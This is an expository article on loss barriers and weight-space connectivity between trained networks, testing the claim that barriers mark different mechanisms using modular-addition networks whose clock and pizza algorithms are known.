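# Testing weight-space connectivity claims on networks whose algorithms are known

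## Loss barriers, permutation symmetry and modular addition

A loss barrier is a rise in error along the straight line from the weights of one trained network to the weights of another. Some researchers hold that a barrier marks a difference of mechanism. One way to test this is to see whether a barrier separates two networks that solve the same task equally well by different algorithms. For most networks nobody can do this, because nobody knows which algorithm the network runs. Small networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, are an exception because researchers have worked out how they compute their answers. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that some of these networks use a "clock" algorithm and others a "pizza" algorithm.

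### Weights, loss and barriers

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The list of all its weights, θ, is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. The loss L(θ) measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones on a set of examples. Training lowers the loss, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly calculates the slope of the loss on a small random batch of examples and moves the weights a little downhill. Two training runs start from different random weights and use the examples in a different order, so they end at different points even when the resulting networks are equally good.

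To measure what lies between two such points, θ₁ and θ₂, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, use this formula for the barrier:

B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α from 0 to 1 of { L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − [αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)] }

The first term is the loss of a blended network, each of whose weights mixes the two originals in the proportion α to 1 − α. The term in square brackets is the loss the blended network would have if loss changed linearly between the two originals. An older definition, still common, subtracts the average of the two original networks' losses instead. The two definitions agree when both networks have the same loss. Otherwise, the older one can give a positive barrier even when the loss changes linearly. For example, if the loss rises linearly from 0.1 to 0.5, the older definition gives a barrier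 of 0.2, while the formula above gives 0. Many experiments measure only the halfway point, which changed the result by less than 0.0001 in tests by Entezari and colleagues.

Two networks are linearly connected if the barrier between them is close to zero. The threshold is a matter of convention. According to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (Sharma, Kwok and colleagues, 2024), researchers typically set it at the sampling noise in their estimate of the loss.

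Nonlinear connectivity is a weaker condition than linear connectivity, because the path can be curved or made of several straight pieces, as long as the loss stays low along it. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, trace the search for such paths back to two methods from 2018. One joined independently trained image classifiers by simple curves or chains of straight segments. The other started with a straight line between the networks, then inserted points and adjusted them until the loss came down. They add that linear connectivity mostly appears when the two runs shared the early part of their training, or when the neurons of the two networks have first been matched.

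### Two neurons in a different order

The reason matching up neurons should matter is easiest to see in a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies x by its incoming weight and applies a ReLU, which passes on positive results and replaces negative ones with zero. The output multiplies each neuron's result by that neuron's outgoing weight and adds the two products.

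Network A has incoming weights 1 and −1, and both its outgoing weights are 1. Its first neuron is active for positive x and its second for negative x, so their sum is |x|. Network B has the same two neurons in the opposite order, with incoming weights −1 and 1, and computes the same function. The task is to return |x| for the inputs 1 and −1, and the loss is the average squared error, so both networks have loss 0. Halfway between them, both incoming weights are 0, so the blended network outputs 0 for every input and the loss is 1. For a general α the loss is (1 − |2α − 1|)², which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so there is a barrier of 1 even though the networks differ only in the order of their neurons.

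Curved paths from A to B also have a barrier in this case, because the first neuron's incoming weight must go from 1 to −1 and therefore pass through 0. At that point only one neuron still responds to x, and only for one sign of x, so the loss is at least ½. But a path of zero loss exists if both networks have a spare third neuron with incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 0. First, outgoing weight shifts gradually from the first neuron to the third, which computes the same function. The first neuron's outgoing weight is now 0, so its incoming weight can move to −1 without changing the loss. Outgoing weight then shifts from the second neuron to the first, the second neuron's incoming weight moves to 1, and outgoing weight shifts from the third neuron to the second. The straight line still has its barrier of 1, so the two enlarged networks are nonlinearly connected but not linearly connected.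 Entezari and colleagues cite a general theorem that one extra neuron per layer is enough to join all the reordered copies of a minimal zero-loss network into a single connected set.

For a network with one hidden layer of any size, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, put the symmetry in one line. Such a network computes W₂η(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ hold the incoming and outgoing weights and η is the function that each neuron applies. If P is a matrix that reorders the neurons, then

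W₂Pᵀ η(PW₁x) = W₂ η(W₁x)

because η acts on each neuron separately, so that Pᵀ simply undoes P. A layer of n neurons has n! possible orders. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, put the count at about 10³⁴⁹⁸ for a network of three layers with 512 neurons each. Ordinary training has no preference among them. The random starting weights treat all neurons alike, and whatever order chance sets at the start, training carries forward. Two runs that learn the same features will therefore almost always put them on different neurons.

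### The permutation conjecture

Entezari and colleagues proposed that this arbitrary numbering of neurons accounts for the barriers between independently trained networks. They conjectured that most SGD solutions belong to a set whose members have no barrier between them once their neurons are suitably reordered. The formal version applies only to networks whose layers have more than some unspecified number of neurons. Sharma and colleagues point out that people often misquote the conjecture. A weak reading allows each pair of networks its own reordering. The formal conjecture is the strong reading, which requires one reordering per network that works for all pairs at once. The experiments mostly support the weak reading, which is enough for comparing two networks.

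Testing these claims requires finding the reordering, which is called alignment. Weight matching looks for the order of network B's neurons that brings its weights closest to network A's. Activation matching runs both networks on the same examples and pairs the neurons whose outputs agree best. Activation matching is a standard assignment problem that can be solved exactly and quickly, but weight matching is intractable in general for networks with more than one hidden layer, so researchers use an approximate search for it.

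The original evidence for the conjecture was indirect. Entezari and colleagues trained more than 3,000 networks and showed that barriers between independent runs closely resemble barriers between random reorderings of a single network. Ainsworth and colleagues objected that this would also be true if every solution had a barrier to every other, reordered or not. They provided more direct evidence by finding reorderings that removed the barrier for simple networks on the MNIST handwritten digits, and for very wide versions of ResNet-20, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. On the much larger ImageNet collection, reordering reduced the barrier by 67%.

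The barrier that remains after alignment depends heavily on network width. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) still found large barriers after aligning ResNet-20 networks of standard and double width. Such a failure is hard to interpret, because the right reordering may not exist or the search may have missed it among an astronomical number of candidates. Ainsworth and colleagues concede that the conjecture is close to impossible to disprove for any realistically wide network. Leftover barriers can also have a more mundane cause. *REPAIR* (2022) describes a "variance collapse" in averaged networks, in which the neurons' outputs vary less from one input to the next than in either original network, until those in the deeper layers are almost constant. Rescaling the neurons to restore the lost variation lowers the barrier without changing the matching.

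A low barrier can also be hard to interpret. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged very wide networks without aligning them, then recalibrated the result by scaling its output scores by a single factor. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the barrier at the halfway point was 0.087, compared with 0.173 when they aligned the networks first. Their explanation is that the average of two very wide networks can keep both sets of features with little interference, so it behaves like a vote between the originals. If so, a near-zero barrier between very wide networks does not show that the neurons of one have counterparts in the other.

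Other changes besides reordering neurons also leave a network's function unchanged. For example, one can double a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones. Entezari and colleagues set this symmetry aside because SGD tends to balance the incoming and outgoing weights. Bürgin and colleagues add approximate symmetries, which preserve the network's outputs only on the inputs it actually receives. For transformers, the architecture used in language models and several of the addition networks, Kiss and colleagues credit the first demonstration of linear connectivity to a method that allows a broader class of symmetries than permutations.

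The closest case in this literature to the opening question is a pair of networks that Ainsworth and colleagues built by hand. The networks classify whether a point in a square lies in the upper left quarter, which requires checking both its horizontal and vertical coordinates. Both have two hidden layers of two neurons and solve the task perfectly, but one checks the vertical coordinate in its first layer and the horizontal in its second, while the other does the reverse. None of the four ways to reorder the neurons removes the loss barrier between them. So a difference in how two networks organize the same computation can produce a barrier that permutation symmetry doesn't explain. The example doesn't refute the conjecture, which covers only SGD solutions, and it doesn't show whether training ever produces such a pair.

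### Addition on a clock face

Modular addition is the task of computing (a + b) mod p: add two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1, and subtract p if the sum is p or more. On a clock face p is 12, so 8 + 6 = 2. All possible questions fit in a table with p rows and p columns. For p = 59, the value Zhong and colleagues use, the table has 3,481 entries. Nanda, Chan and colleagues chose p = 113 for the main experiment in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), which gives 12,769 entries. They trained a small transformer on 30% of the entries and tested it on the rest. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses the same split, which comes to about 3,830 entries for training and 8,939 for testing. Memorizing the training entries would not help a network answer the other 70%. The networks in these experiments do learn to answer those correctly, though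 often long after they have fitted the training entries, a delay known as grokking.

The trained networks typically place the numbers on a circle, as a clock does. The simplest arrangement puts a at the angle 2πa/p, so that each step from one number to the next is 1/p of a full turn. A network can also take longer steps. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/p, with coordinates

(cos(2πka/p), sin(2πka/p))

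and each step covers k/p of a turn. On a twelve-hour dial with k = 5, the number 1 would sit at five o'clock, 2 at ten o'clock and 3 at three o'clock. Addition works just as well on this scrambled dial, because the angles of a and b still add up to the angle of a + b once one drops full turns. With k = 2 the twelve-hour dial breaks down, since 0 and 6 land on the same spot. When p is prime that cannot happen, and every frequency from 1 to p − 1 gives each number its own place. Frequencies k and p − k are mirror images of each other, which leaves (p − 1)/2 that really differ, or 56 when p is 113. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely relied on five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

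Modular addition suits a study of barriers partly because its table is finite and small. At each point of a path, one can run the blended network on every entry and compute the exact loss, separately for training and held-out entries. A small barrier therefore cannot be the result of sampling noise, as it could be for an image classifier, whose loss is estimated from a sample of images.

The other is that the weights are legible. In the simplest set-up, from Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), each input number is a list of p digits, all zero except for a 1 in the place that stands for the number. The weight from place a to a hidden neuron is that neuron's response to a, so one can plot it against a. In a trained network the plot is close to a cosine wave, cos(2πka/p + φ), where the phase φ sets where on its cycle the wave starts. Gromov also wrote down a complete set of such waves,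 for incoming and outgoing weights, that solves the task without training once the hidden layer is wide enough. Gradient descent finds weights close to these.

Removing frequencies from a trained network tests this reading. When Nanda and colleagues deleted the five key frequencies, performance fell to chance, and when they deleted the other 95% of frequencies, it improved slightly. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) accordingly treats the algorithm for addition as fully reverse-engineered, in contrast to modular multiplication. Multiplication networks had seemed to use all frequencies at once, until the paper's analysis used waves suited to multiplication and found a tidy pattern there too. How legible the weights are therefore depends on the kind of wave used to analyze them, and the right kind for addition is already known.

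Differences in frequency also create a problem that the two-neuron example doesn't have. If one network uses frequencies 14 and 35 and another uses 20 and 50, alignment can renumber the neurons but can't turn a wave of frequency 14 into one of frequency 20. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies out of 56, so two runs may follow the same algorithm and still have few neurons that correspond. Wide networks like Gromov's avoid part of this problem because they tend to contain several copies of every frequency, but the copies have different phases, which vary from run to run.

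## The claim that a loss barrier marks a different mechanism

The claim that a loss barrier marks a different mechanism comes from two studies of networks whose algorithms nobody knows. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal et al., 2022) compared text classifiers. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow et al., 2023) compared image classifiers and stated the claim as a general conjecture. Both studies inferred a network's mechanism from its answers to altered inputs, which is reasonable when the weights can't be interpreted. But this method can fail for modular addition, because two networks can answer every possible question correctly and still compute the answers differently.

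### Mechanism as a pattern of invariance

In many photo collections, the background predicts the object well. One network may learn to recognize objects by shape and another by background, and both will be accurate on similar photographs. Putting the objects in front of random backgrounds distinguishes the two networks, because only the one that relies on the background becomes less accurate.

Lubana and colleagues generalize this test. They assume that independent hidden variables, such as shape and background, generate each input, and that the input determines the variables uniquely. A unit intervention sets variable i to some value α and generates the input again with everything else unchanged. A network with weights θ is invariant to that intervention if random changes of this kind leave its loss on a dataset D where it was:

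L(f(D; θ)) = average over α of L(f(D with variable i set to α; θ))

Here f stands for the network's outputs. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same interventions.

The definition covers which attributes a network uses, but not how it uses them. Two networks that ignore the background and depend on shape count as similar even if one detects outlines and the other detects parts. This definition suited the paper's aim of finding and removing a network's reliance on misleading attributes.

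In Conjecture 1, Lubana and colleagues propose that two networks with low loss on the same dataset must be mechanistically dissimilar if no symmetry of the architecture removes the loss barrier on the straight line between them. The main text allows all architectural symmetries, while the appendix restates the conjecture with permutations only. They expect this restriction to make little difference, for much the same reason that Entezari and colleagues set aside the rescaling of neurons.

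The contrapositive of the conjecture is that two networks with the same invariances always have a barrier-free line between them, once the right symmetry is applied. The conjecture doesn't imply the converse, that linearly connected networks share a mechanism, so it doesn't support any conclusion from a barrier of zero.

*Mechanistic Lens on Mode Connectivity*, a 2022 workshop version of the same work, states the converse as its finding: networks with different mechanisms are separated by a loss barrier. The 2023 paper gives an exception, which a network with two weights can illustrate. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₁ and x₂ both always equal the target in the training data. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) then both fit the data perfectly, and so does every point on the straight line between them. But changing x₁ alone makes the first network's answers wrong and doesn't affect the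 second's. Lubana and colleagues consider such cases mainly theoretical. They think a straight line can join two mechanisms only if the mechanisms are about equally complex, and that SGD tends to learn all the equally simple attributes at once, so trained networks would rarely differ in this way.

Lubana and colleagues' one theorem on linear paths also concerns the converse of Conjecture 1, that different mechanisms imply a barrier, although they present it as verifying the conjecture in a simple setting. It covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and equal, positive outgoing weights. Along a straight line between two such networks, each neuron's output for a given input is a convex function of the position on the line. A sum of convex functions can stay constant only if each one is linear, so the loss can stay at zero along the line only if no neuron switches on or off. Lubana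 and colleagues therefore argue that networks relying on attributes of different complexity cannot be linearly connected, because their neurons are active on different inputs.

The setting is also very restrictive. With only positive outgoing weights, the output is convex in the input too. A convex function cannot fit the paper's more complex attributes, whose labels alternate between 0 and 1 along a line, so a network that relied on such an attribute alone could not reach the zero loss that the theorem assumes.

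### The cue experiments

The main support for the conjecture is therefore experimental. Lubana and colleagues added a 3 × 3 pixel box to CIFAR-10 photographs, whose position indicated the correct class. Networks tend to learn the simplest attribute that works, so a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on these pictures learned to rely on the box. A second one, trained on the original photographs, had to use their content. The researchers tested both on pictures with the box, without it, with the box in a random place, and with the box in place but the photograph replaced by one from another class. Moving the box greatly reduced the first network's accuracy but did not affect the second's, so the two are mechanistically dissimilar.

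On the straight line between them accuracy collapsed, and activation matching did not repair it. A slightly curved path worked. Lubana and colleagues used

γ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂

where t runs from 0 to 1 and θ₁₂ is a third set of weights that bends the path. They trained θ₁₂ so that random points on the path had low loss. Some low-loss path was to be expected, given a general theorem about overparameterized networks, but not one this simple. The networks along it performed well only on the kind of data used to find the path. On the altered pictures their accuracy changed from one end to the other, so the mechanism changes along the way without any rise in the original loss.

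In this result, a difference of mechanism and a barrier occur together, which fits the conjecture but hardly tests it. A violation would be two networks that behave alike and still have a barrier between them. The paper's fine-tuning experiments come closer to a test. Lubana and colleagues first trained networks on pictures with boxes, then trained them for 100 more passes on pictures without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network stayed linearly connected to the original and kept relying on the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network stopped relying on the box. When the box had perfectly predicted the class in the first round of training, a barrier and a change of behavior appeared at every learning rate.

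The pairs that behaved alike were connected, as the conjecture requires. But each of those pairs shared a long stretch of training, which by itself makes linear connectivity likely. Independently trained networks would be a harder test. Kiss and colleagues still found large barriers between ResNet-20s of ordinary width after aligning them, so those pairs are possible counterexamples. If they respond alike to interventions, either the conjecture is false or the alignment search missed the right symmetry.

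Lubana and colleagues also tried creating a barrier on purpose. Their method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, trains a network to have high loss on the line between its new and earlier weights. A second loss term makes the network's internal responses to pictures with and without the box more similar. They used 2,500 clean pictures to fine-tune a network originally trained on pictures of which 60% had a box. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy was 75.7% on pictures without a box, but only 23.6% when the box was in a random place. With the new method, it was 74.1% and 73.4%.

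The barrier term's contribution to this result varied by dataset. On CIFAR-10, the network still reached 69.3% accuracy with randomly placed boxes when the term was dropped. The term mattered far more on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. When the photograph and the box indicated different classes, the network chose the box's class in 81.6% of cases without the term and in 14.6% with it. The term does not account for neuron order, so a network could satisfy it by shuffling its neurons and keeping its mechanism. This did not happen, which is some evidence that a barrier accompanies a change in mechanism, at least for a network that starts from the old weights and moves away.

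### Text classifiers with a common starting point

Juneja and colleagues studied classifiers fine-tuned from BERT, a pretrained language model. The runs for each task started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random seed, which affected the order of the examples and, for two of the three tasks, the starting weights of the final layer. The largest comparison used 100 classifiers trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A classifier can often get this right by checking whether the two sentences share the same words, but this shortcut fails on pairs such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat".

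Juneja and colleagues measured the loss on a sample of 512 ordinary examples, at steps of one tenth along the straight line between each pair of classifiers. Their main measure was the convexity gap, the highest barrier between any two points on the line, not just its ends. They then grouped the classifiers so that gaps within a group were small. The table gives each group's average score on ordinary examples and on harder ones that test how the classifiers generalize. The F1 score and the Matthews correlation both measure accuracy, and a perfect score is 1.

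| Task | Test | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | Ordinary examples, accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| | Word-overlap traps, accuracy | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Are two questions duplicates? | Ordinary examples, F1 | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| | Questions with reordered words, F1 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| Is a sentence grammatical? | Ordinary examples, Matthews correlation | 0.601 | 0.600 |
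| | Examples from other publications, Matthews correlation | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The first task gives the clearest result. The two groups do almost equally well on ordinary sentences, but the larger group gets three times as many trap sentences right, though it still gets most of them wrong. The 12 networks in the smaller group seem to ignore word order, while the others are sensitive to grammatical structure. For the duplicate questions, ordinary performance separates the groups better than the special test with reordered words does, and Juneja and colleagues accept that this test may not capture the real difference. In the grammar task, the smaller group is a single network out of 48.

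Neuron order probably doesn't explain the barriers. When Juneja and colleagues applied the alignment methods of Ainsworth and colleagues, the best match they found was the neurons' existing order, as one might expect of networks with a common starting point. They also found curved paths between the groups along which the ordinary loss stayed nearly constant, though the loss on the traps rose in the middle. On the straight lines, the ordinary loss rose.

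Other results in the paper suggest a weaker link between barriers and strategies. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, produced classifiers with barriers of similar size but no clear groups. With the convexity gap, a classifier's position relative to the two groups had a correlation of more than 0.65 in magnitude with its accuracy on the traps, compared with 0.49 for ordinary barrier height. Distance between the weights sorted the classifiers about as well as the convexity gap, so a barrier may partly reflect how far apart two runs ended up. However, Juneja and colleagues observed that distance rose more steeply with barrier size within a group than between groups, which suggests that distance does not fully explain the barriers.

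### Low barriers without a shared mechanism

Later work mostly addresses the converse, and it suggests the exceptions are less theoretical than Lubana and colleagues supposed. Ito and colleagues found that very wide networks could be averaged without alignment, and that the average remained accurate even after one network's neurons were randomly reordered. Correspondence between the networks' neurons therefore cannot explain the average's accuracy.

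A follow-up, *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, 2026), gets the same effect at smaller widths by ordering the neurons so that, ideally, the signals of one network produce no response in the weights of the other. With this ordering, adding the weights of a network trained on handwritten digits to those of a network trained on pictures of clothing produced a network that approximated a combination of both networks' predictions. This shows that merged weights can carry two unrelated computations side by side, though it isn't a strict counterexample to the converse, which concerns networks with low loss on the same data.

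A 2022 study by Yunis and colleagues, which forms a chapter of the thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), gives similar evidence. It examined sets of networks that enclose a whole region of low loss. Each network was highly accurate, yet all the members of a set shared only a small number of correct predictions. Networks can rely on the same attributes and still make different mistakes, so this result hints that the claim is wrong but does not refute it.

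### What the definition implies for modular addition

Neither Juneja and colleagues nor Lubana and colleagues studied modular addition. The argument below is an inference from the definition of mechanistic similarity, not a published result.

Two networks that correctly answer every pair in the p × p table of inputs will agree with each other before and after any intervention on the hidden variables, a and b. Each intervention turns one pair in the table into another, which both networks also answer correctly. This holds whether they use the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm or a lookup table. One can train on the entire table, as *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) does, so that no held-out pairs remain on which the networks might disagree.

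The conclusion also holds under the formal definition, which uses average loss rather than answers. Suppose a random number replaces a, while the label remains the original sum. The label is now unrelated to the network's input, so any network is right in 1 of p cases, and its average cross-entropy loss is at least ln p, or about 4.73 for p = 113. Every network that has learned the task has a far lower loss before the intervention, so none is invariant to changes in a or, by the same reasoning, in b. If one instead updates the label to match the new input, the intervention only reshuffles the table and the average loss stays the same, so all networks, including untrained ones, are invariant to both interventions. With either choice of label, any two networks that have mastered the table are mechanistically similar.

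Choosing other hidden variables doesn't help. When p is odd, the sum and difference of a and b mod p also determine the pair. If we keep the original label, every successful network is invariant to changes in the difference and none is invariant to changes in the sum, so they are again all similar.

If Conjecture 1 is true, any two SGD-trained networks of the same architecture that master the table must be linearly connected after some symmetry. A barrier that survived every symmetry would refute the conjecture as written, even if it lay between two clock networks with different frequencies rather than between a clock and a pizza network. Ainsworth and colleagues built a pair by hand that already has such a barrier, but the conjecture is mainly about networks trained with SGD.

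A defender of the conjecture could object that we should compare the networks' losses on each pair of inputs. Two networks that are always right can still be more confident about different pairs, and Zhong and colleagues use such patterns to tell clock from pizza networks. This comparison could therefore separate the two algorithms by behavior alone. But it could also separate two clock networks with different frequencies, and if almost any two training runs are dissimilar, we learn little from the conjecture. A defender could also suggest testing inputs that aren't in the table, such as an equal mixture of 3 and 5, but the definition excludes these because no values of the hidden variables generate them.

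Whether a barrier violates the conjecture also depends on which symmetries count. The approximate symmetries of Bürgin and colleagues need to hold only on the inputs a network receives, and in modular addition those are all the inputs there are. If any change of weights that preserves the outputs on those inputs were a symmetry, one could replace a clock network with a pizza network that gives the same scores and call the replacement a symmetry. The conjecture would then be close to empty. Allowing too few symmetries would make the conjecture too easy to violate. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that in some multi-layer regression problems, the barrier between solutions related by a symmetry can be arbitrarily high, even with reordering of neurons in the first two layers. A barrier that remains after permutation alone therefore does not yet violate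 the version in the main text.

The remaining way to save the conjecture is to redefine "mechanism" as what happens inside the network. This is the word's usual meaning in mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes the field as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behavior. If a mechanism is a circuit, meaning particular neurons and weights, the conjecture is true but trivial, because networks with a barrier between them must have different weights. If a mechanism is an algorithm, the conjecture could be false. A lasting barrier between a clock network and a pizza network would support it, provided the two use different algorithms, while a lasting barrier between two clock networks would refute it.

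## How the clock and pizza circuits compute a modular sum

The clock and pizza circuits both begin by placing the inputs a and b on a circle, and both end by giving every candidate answer c a score, or logit. The candidate with the highest score is the network's answer. The circuits use different algorithms between these steps. The clock circuit multiplies the coordinates of the two inputs to get the angle that represents a + b, while the pizza circuit adds the two positions as vectors and gets the sum from the direction of the result.

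In the formulas below, x = 2πka/p, y = 2πkb/p and z = 2πkc/p are the angles of a, b and c on the dial of frequency k.

### The clock circuit

The circuit that Nanda and colleagues found has three steps. First, the embedding, a table of weights that turns each input number into a list of coordinates, supplies cos x, sin x, cos y and sin y. Second, the network combines these by the formulas for the sum of two angles:

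cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

Third, the output weights multiply the results by cos z and sin z and add them up:

cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z = cos(x + y − z) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

This score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer. For example, on a twelve-hour dial, 8 + 6 gives 2. With k = 1, the answer 2 scores 1, and the neighboring answers 1 and 3 each score 0.87.

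On larger dials, the correct answer barely outscores its neighbors. With p = 113 and frequency k = 14, a candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998. A second frequency, 35, rules out that candidate by giving it a score of −0.990. A candidate that is off by 16 scores high at both frequencies (0.99 and 0.96), but its score at frequency 52 is negative. The network therefore adds up the scores from a few frequencies, since only the correct answer scores high at all of them.

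The multiplication in the second step is hard for most network layers, which only add up weighted inputs and apply a simple function such as ReLU. A transformer can also multiply in its attention layer. The network reads a, b and an equals sign, and it produces its answer at the equals sign. Each of its four attention heads brings information there from a and b as a weighted average, and the weights in this average themselves depend on a and b. In the trained network, the weight on a is close to

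½ + γ[cos(x + φ) − cos(y + φ)]

where γ and φ are constants that differ between heads, and b gets the rest. This formula explains at least 97.9% of the variance in each head's weights. Suppose that φ = 0 and the head passes on the sines of the two angles. Its output is then

½(sin x + sin y) + γ(cos x − cos y)(sin x − sin y)

and the product of the two brackets equals ½ sin 2x + ½ sin 2y − sin(x + y). The last term is the sine of the summed angle, apart from its sign, which later weights can reverse.

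Only two of the four heads multiply in this way, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. The other two have weights on a that add up to almost exactly 1, so together they output the plain sum of the two inputs' waves at all five of the network's frequencies. For frequencies 14, 41 and 42, most of the multiplication must therefore happen in the next layer, which has 512 ReLU neurons.

Nanda and colleagues did not explain how the ReLU neurons do this, but they checked the result. The output weights use ten combinations of the neurons' activity, two for each frequency. These combinations match cos(x + y) and sin(x + y), which explain 93% to 98% of their variance. The clock formula, with one fitted coefficient per frequency, explains 95% of the variance in the final scores. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

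Four more runs with different random seeds used the same algorithm with different sets of frequencies: 2, 9, 19 and 31; 40, 44 and 53; 31, 45, 49 and 52; and 17, 32, 42 and 51. Of the ten possible pairs among the five runs, seven share no frequency and each of the other three shares only one, so permutation alignment would match few neurons.

### The pizza circuit

Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention weights so that they didn't depend on the input. The layers after attention then received little more than the sum of the two embeddings. The network still learned the task and still placed the numbers on circles.

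The midpoint between the positions of a and b has the coordinates

½(cos x + cos y, sin x + sin y) = cos((x − y)/2) · (cos((x + y)/2), sin((x + y)/2))

so it lies on a line through the center of the circle, at half the angle of the sum. If cos((x − y)/2) is negative, the midpoint is on the far side of the center, but still on the same line. All pairs with the same sum share a line, and the points nearest to that line form two opposite slices of the disc, which gives the algorithm its name.

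The network must double the midpoint's angle to get the answer. Doubling also removes the ambiguity between opposite slices, since directions half a turn apart become the same when doubled. Zhong and colleagues show how absolute values can do the doubling. The function |cos t| − |sin t| approximates cos 2t, and a pair of ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, because |u| = ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u). If the midpoint has coordinates u and v, then |u| − |v| approximates the cosine of the doubled angle and (|u + v| − |u − v|)/√2 approximates its sine, both scaled by the midpoint's distance from the center. For 8 + 6 on the twelve-hour dial, the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43). The two formulas give 0.32 and 0.61, a direction of about 63°, which is close to the 60° position of 2.

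The last step is the same as in the clock circuit, and the resulting score is

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The second factor is the clock's score. The first is the midpoint's distance from the center, which depends on how far apart a and b are. This first factor is hard to avoid in a network that treats its two inputs alike. Zhong and colleagues prove that any symmetric linear combination of cos x, sin x, cos y and sin y contains the factor cos((x − y)/2). They therefore identify a pizza circuit by this factor, however its neurons produce it.

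The table shows its effect for p = 12 and k = 1. The clock circuit would give the right answer a score of 1 and the best wrong answer 0.87 in every row.

| Question | Angles of the inputs | Direction of the midpoint | Factor | Score of the right answer | Best wrong score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 6 = 2 | 240° and 180° | 210° | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 11 + 3 = 2 | 330° and 90° | 30° | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
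| 7 + 1 = 8 | 210° and 30° | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two questions have midpoints on opposite sides of the center, and doubling either direction gives 60°, the position of 2. In the third, 7 and 1 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the center. The midpoints for 8 + 2 and 9 + 3 are also at the center, although the answers are 10 and 0. A network that has only the midpoint therefore cannot distinguish 7 + 1, 8 + 2 and 9 + 3.

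When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. For p = 59, the factor can fall to 0.027. Using several frequencies helps because each one places different pairs nearly opposite each other. The pizza network that Zhong and colleagues examined used frequencies 17, 3 and 44. When a and b differ by 26, the factor is 0.027 at frequency 17, but 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44.

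Zhong and colleagues confirmed this by removing all but one circle from the embedding. The pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for particular differences between a and b, as the formula predicts, and to 32.8% overall. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%. The network with ordinary attention, which they classed as a clock, did not fail at particular differences and reached 100% with three circles.

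### Doubling the angle by numerical integration

The recipe with absolute values needs only a few neurons per frequency, but trained networks use many more. One pizza network that Zhong and colleagues analyzed used 44 neurons for a single circle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explain what so many neurons do. They trained 151 transformers with constant attention on addition mod 59 and studied one in detail. Its frequencies were 12, 18, 21 and 22.

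Almost every neuron in this network works at one main frequency and has a phase φᵢ of its own. Its output is close to

ReLU[cos((x − y)/2) · cos((x + y)/2 + φᵢ)]

and the weight from the neuron to candidate c is proportional to cos(z + 2φᵢ). The phase on the output side is thus twice the phase on the input side. For frequency 12 this relation held almost exactly, with an R² above 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

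If the phases are spread evenly around the circle, then adding up the neurons' contributions approximates an integral over all phases:

∫ ReLU[cos((x + y)/2 + φ)] · cos(z + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(x + y − z)

where φ runs from −π to π. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle under the curve, as in the usual way of estimating an area. The right-hand side is the clock's score, and multiplying it by the size of cos((x − y)/2), which is the same for every neuron, gives the pizza's score. The sign of cos((x − y)/2) has no effect. Reversing it is equivalent to shifting every φ by half a turn, which shifts 2φ by a full turn and leaves the integral unchanged. This is how the circuit gives the same answer for two opposite slices.

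In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the sum over neurons differed from the integral by 3% to 5%. They also proved bounds on the error without running the network on every pair of inputs, but these were looser, at 48% to 70%. The other runs were less uniform. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency on its input and output sides. The measured errors were all below 10% for 82% of the 358 frequencies in those networks, so integration describes most of these networks well, but not all of them.

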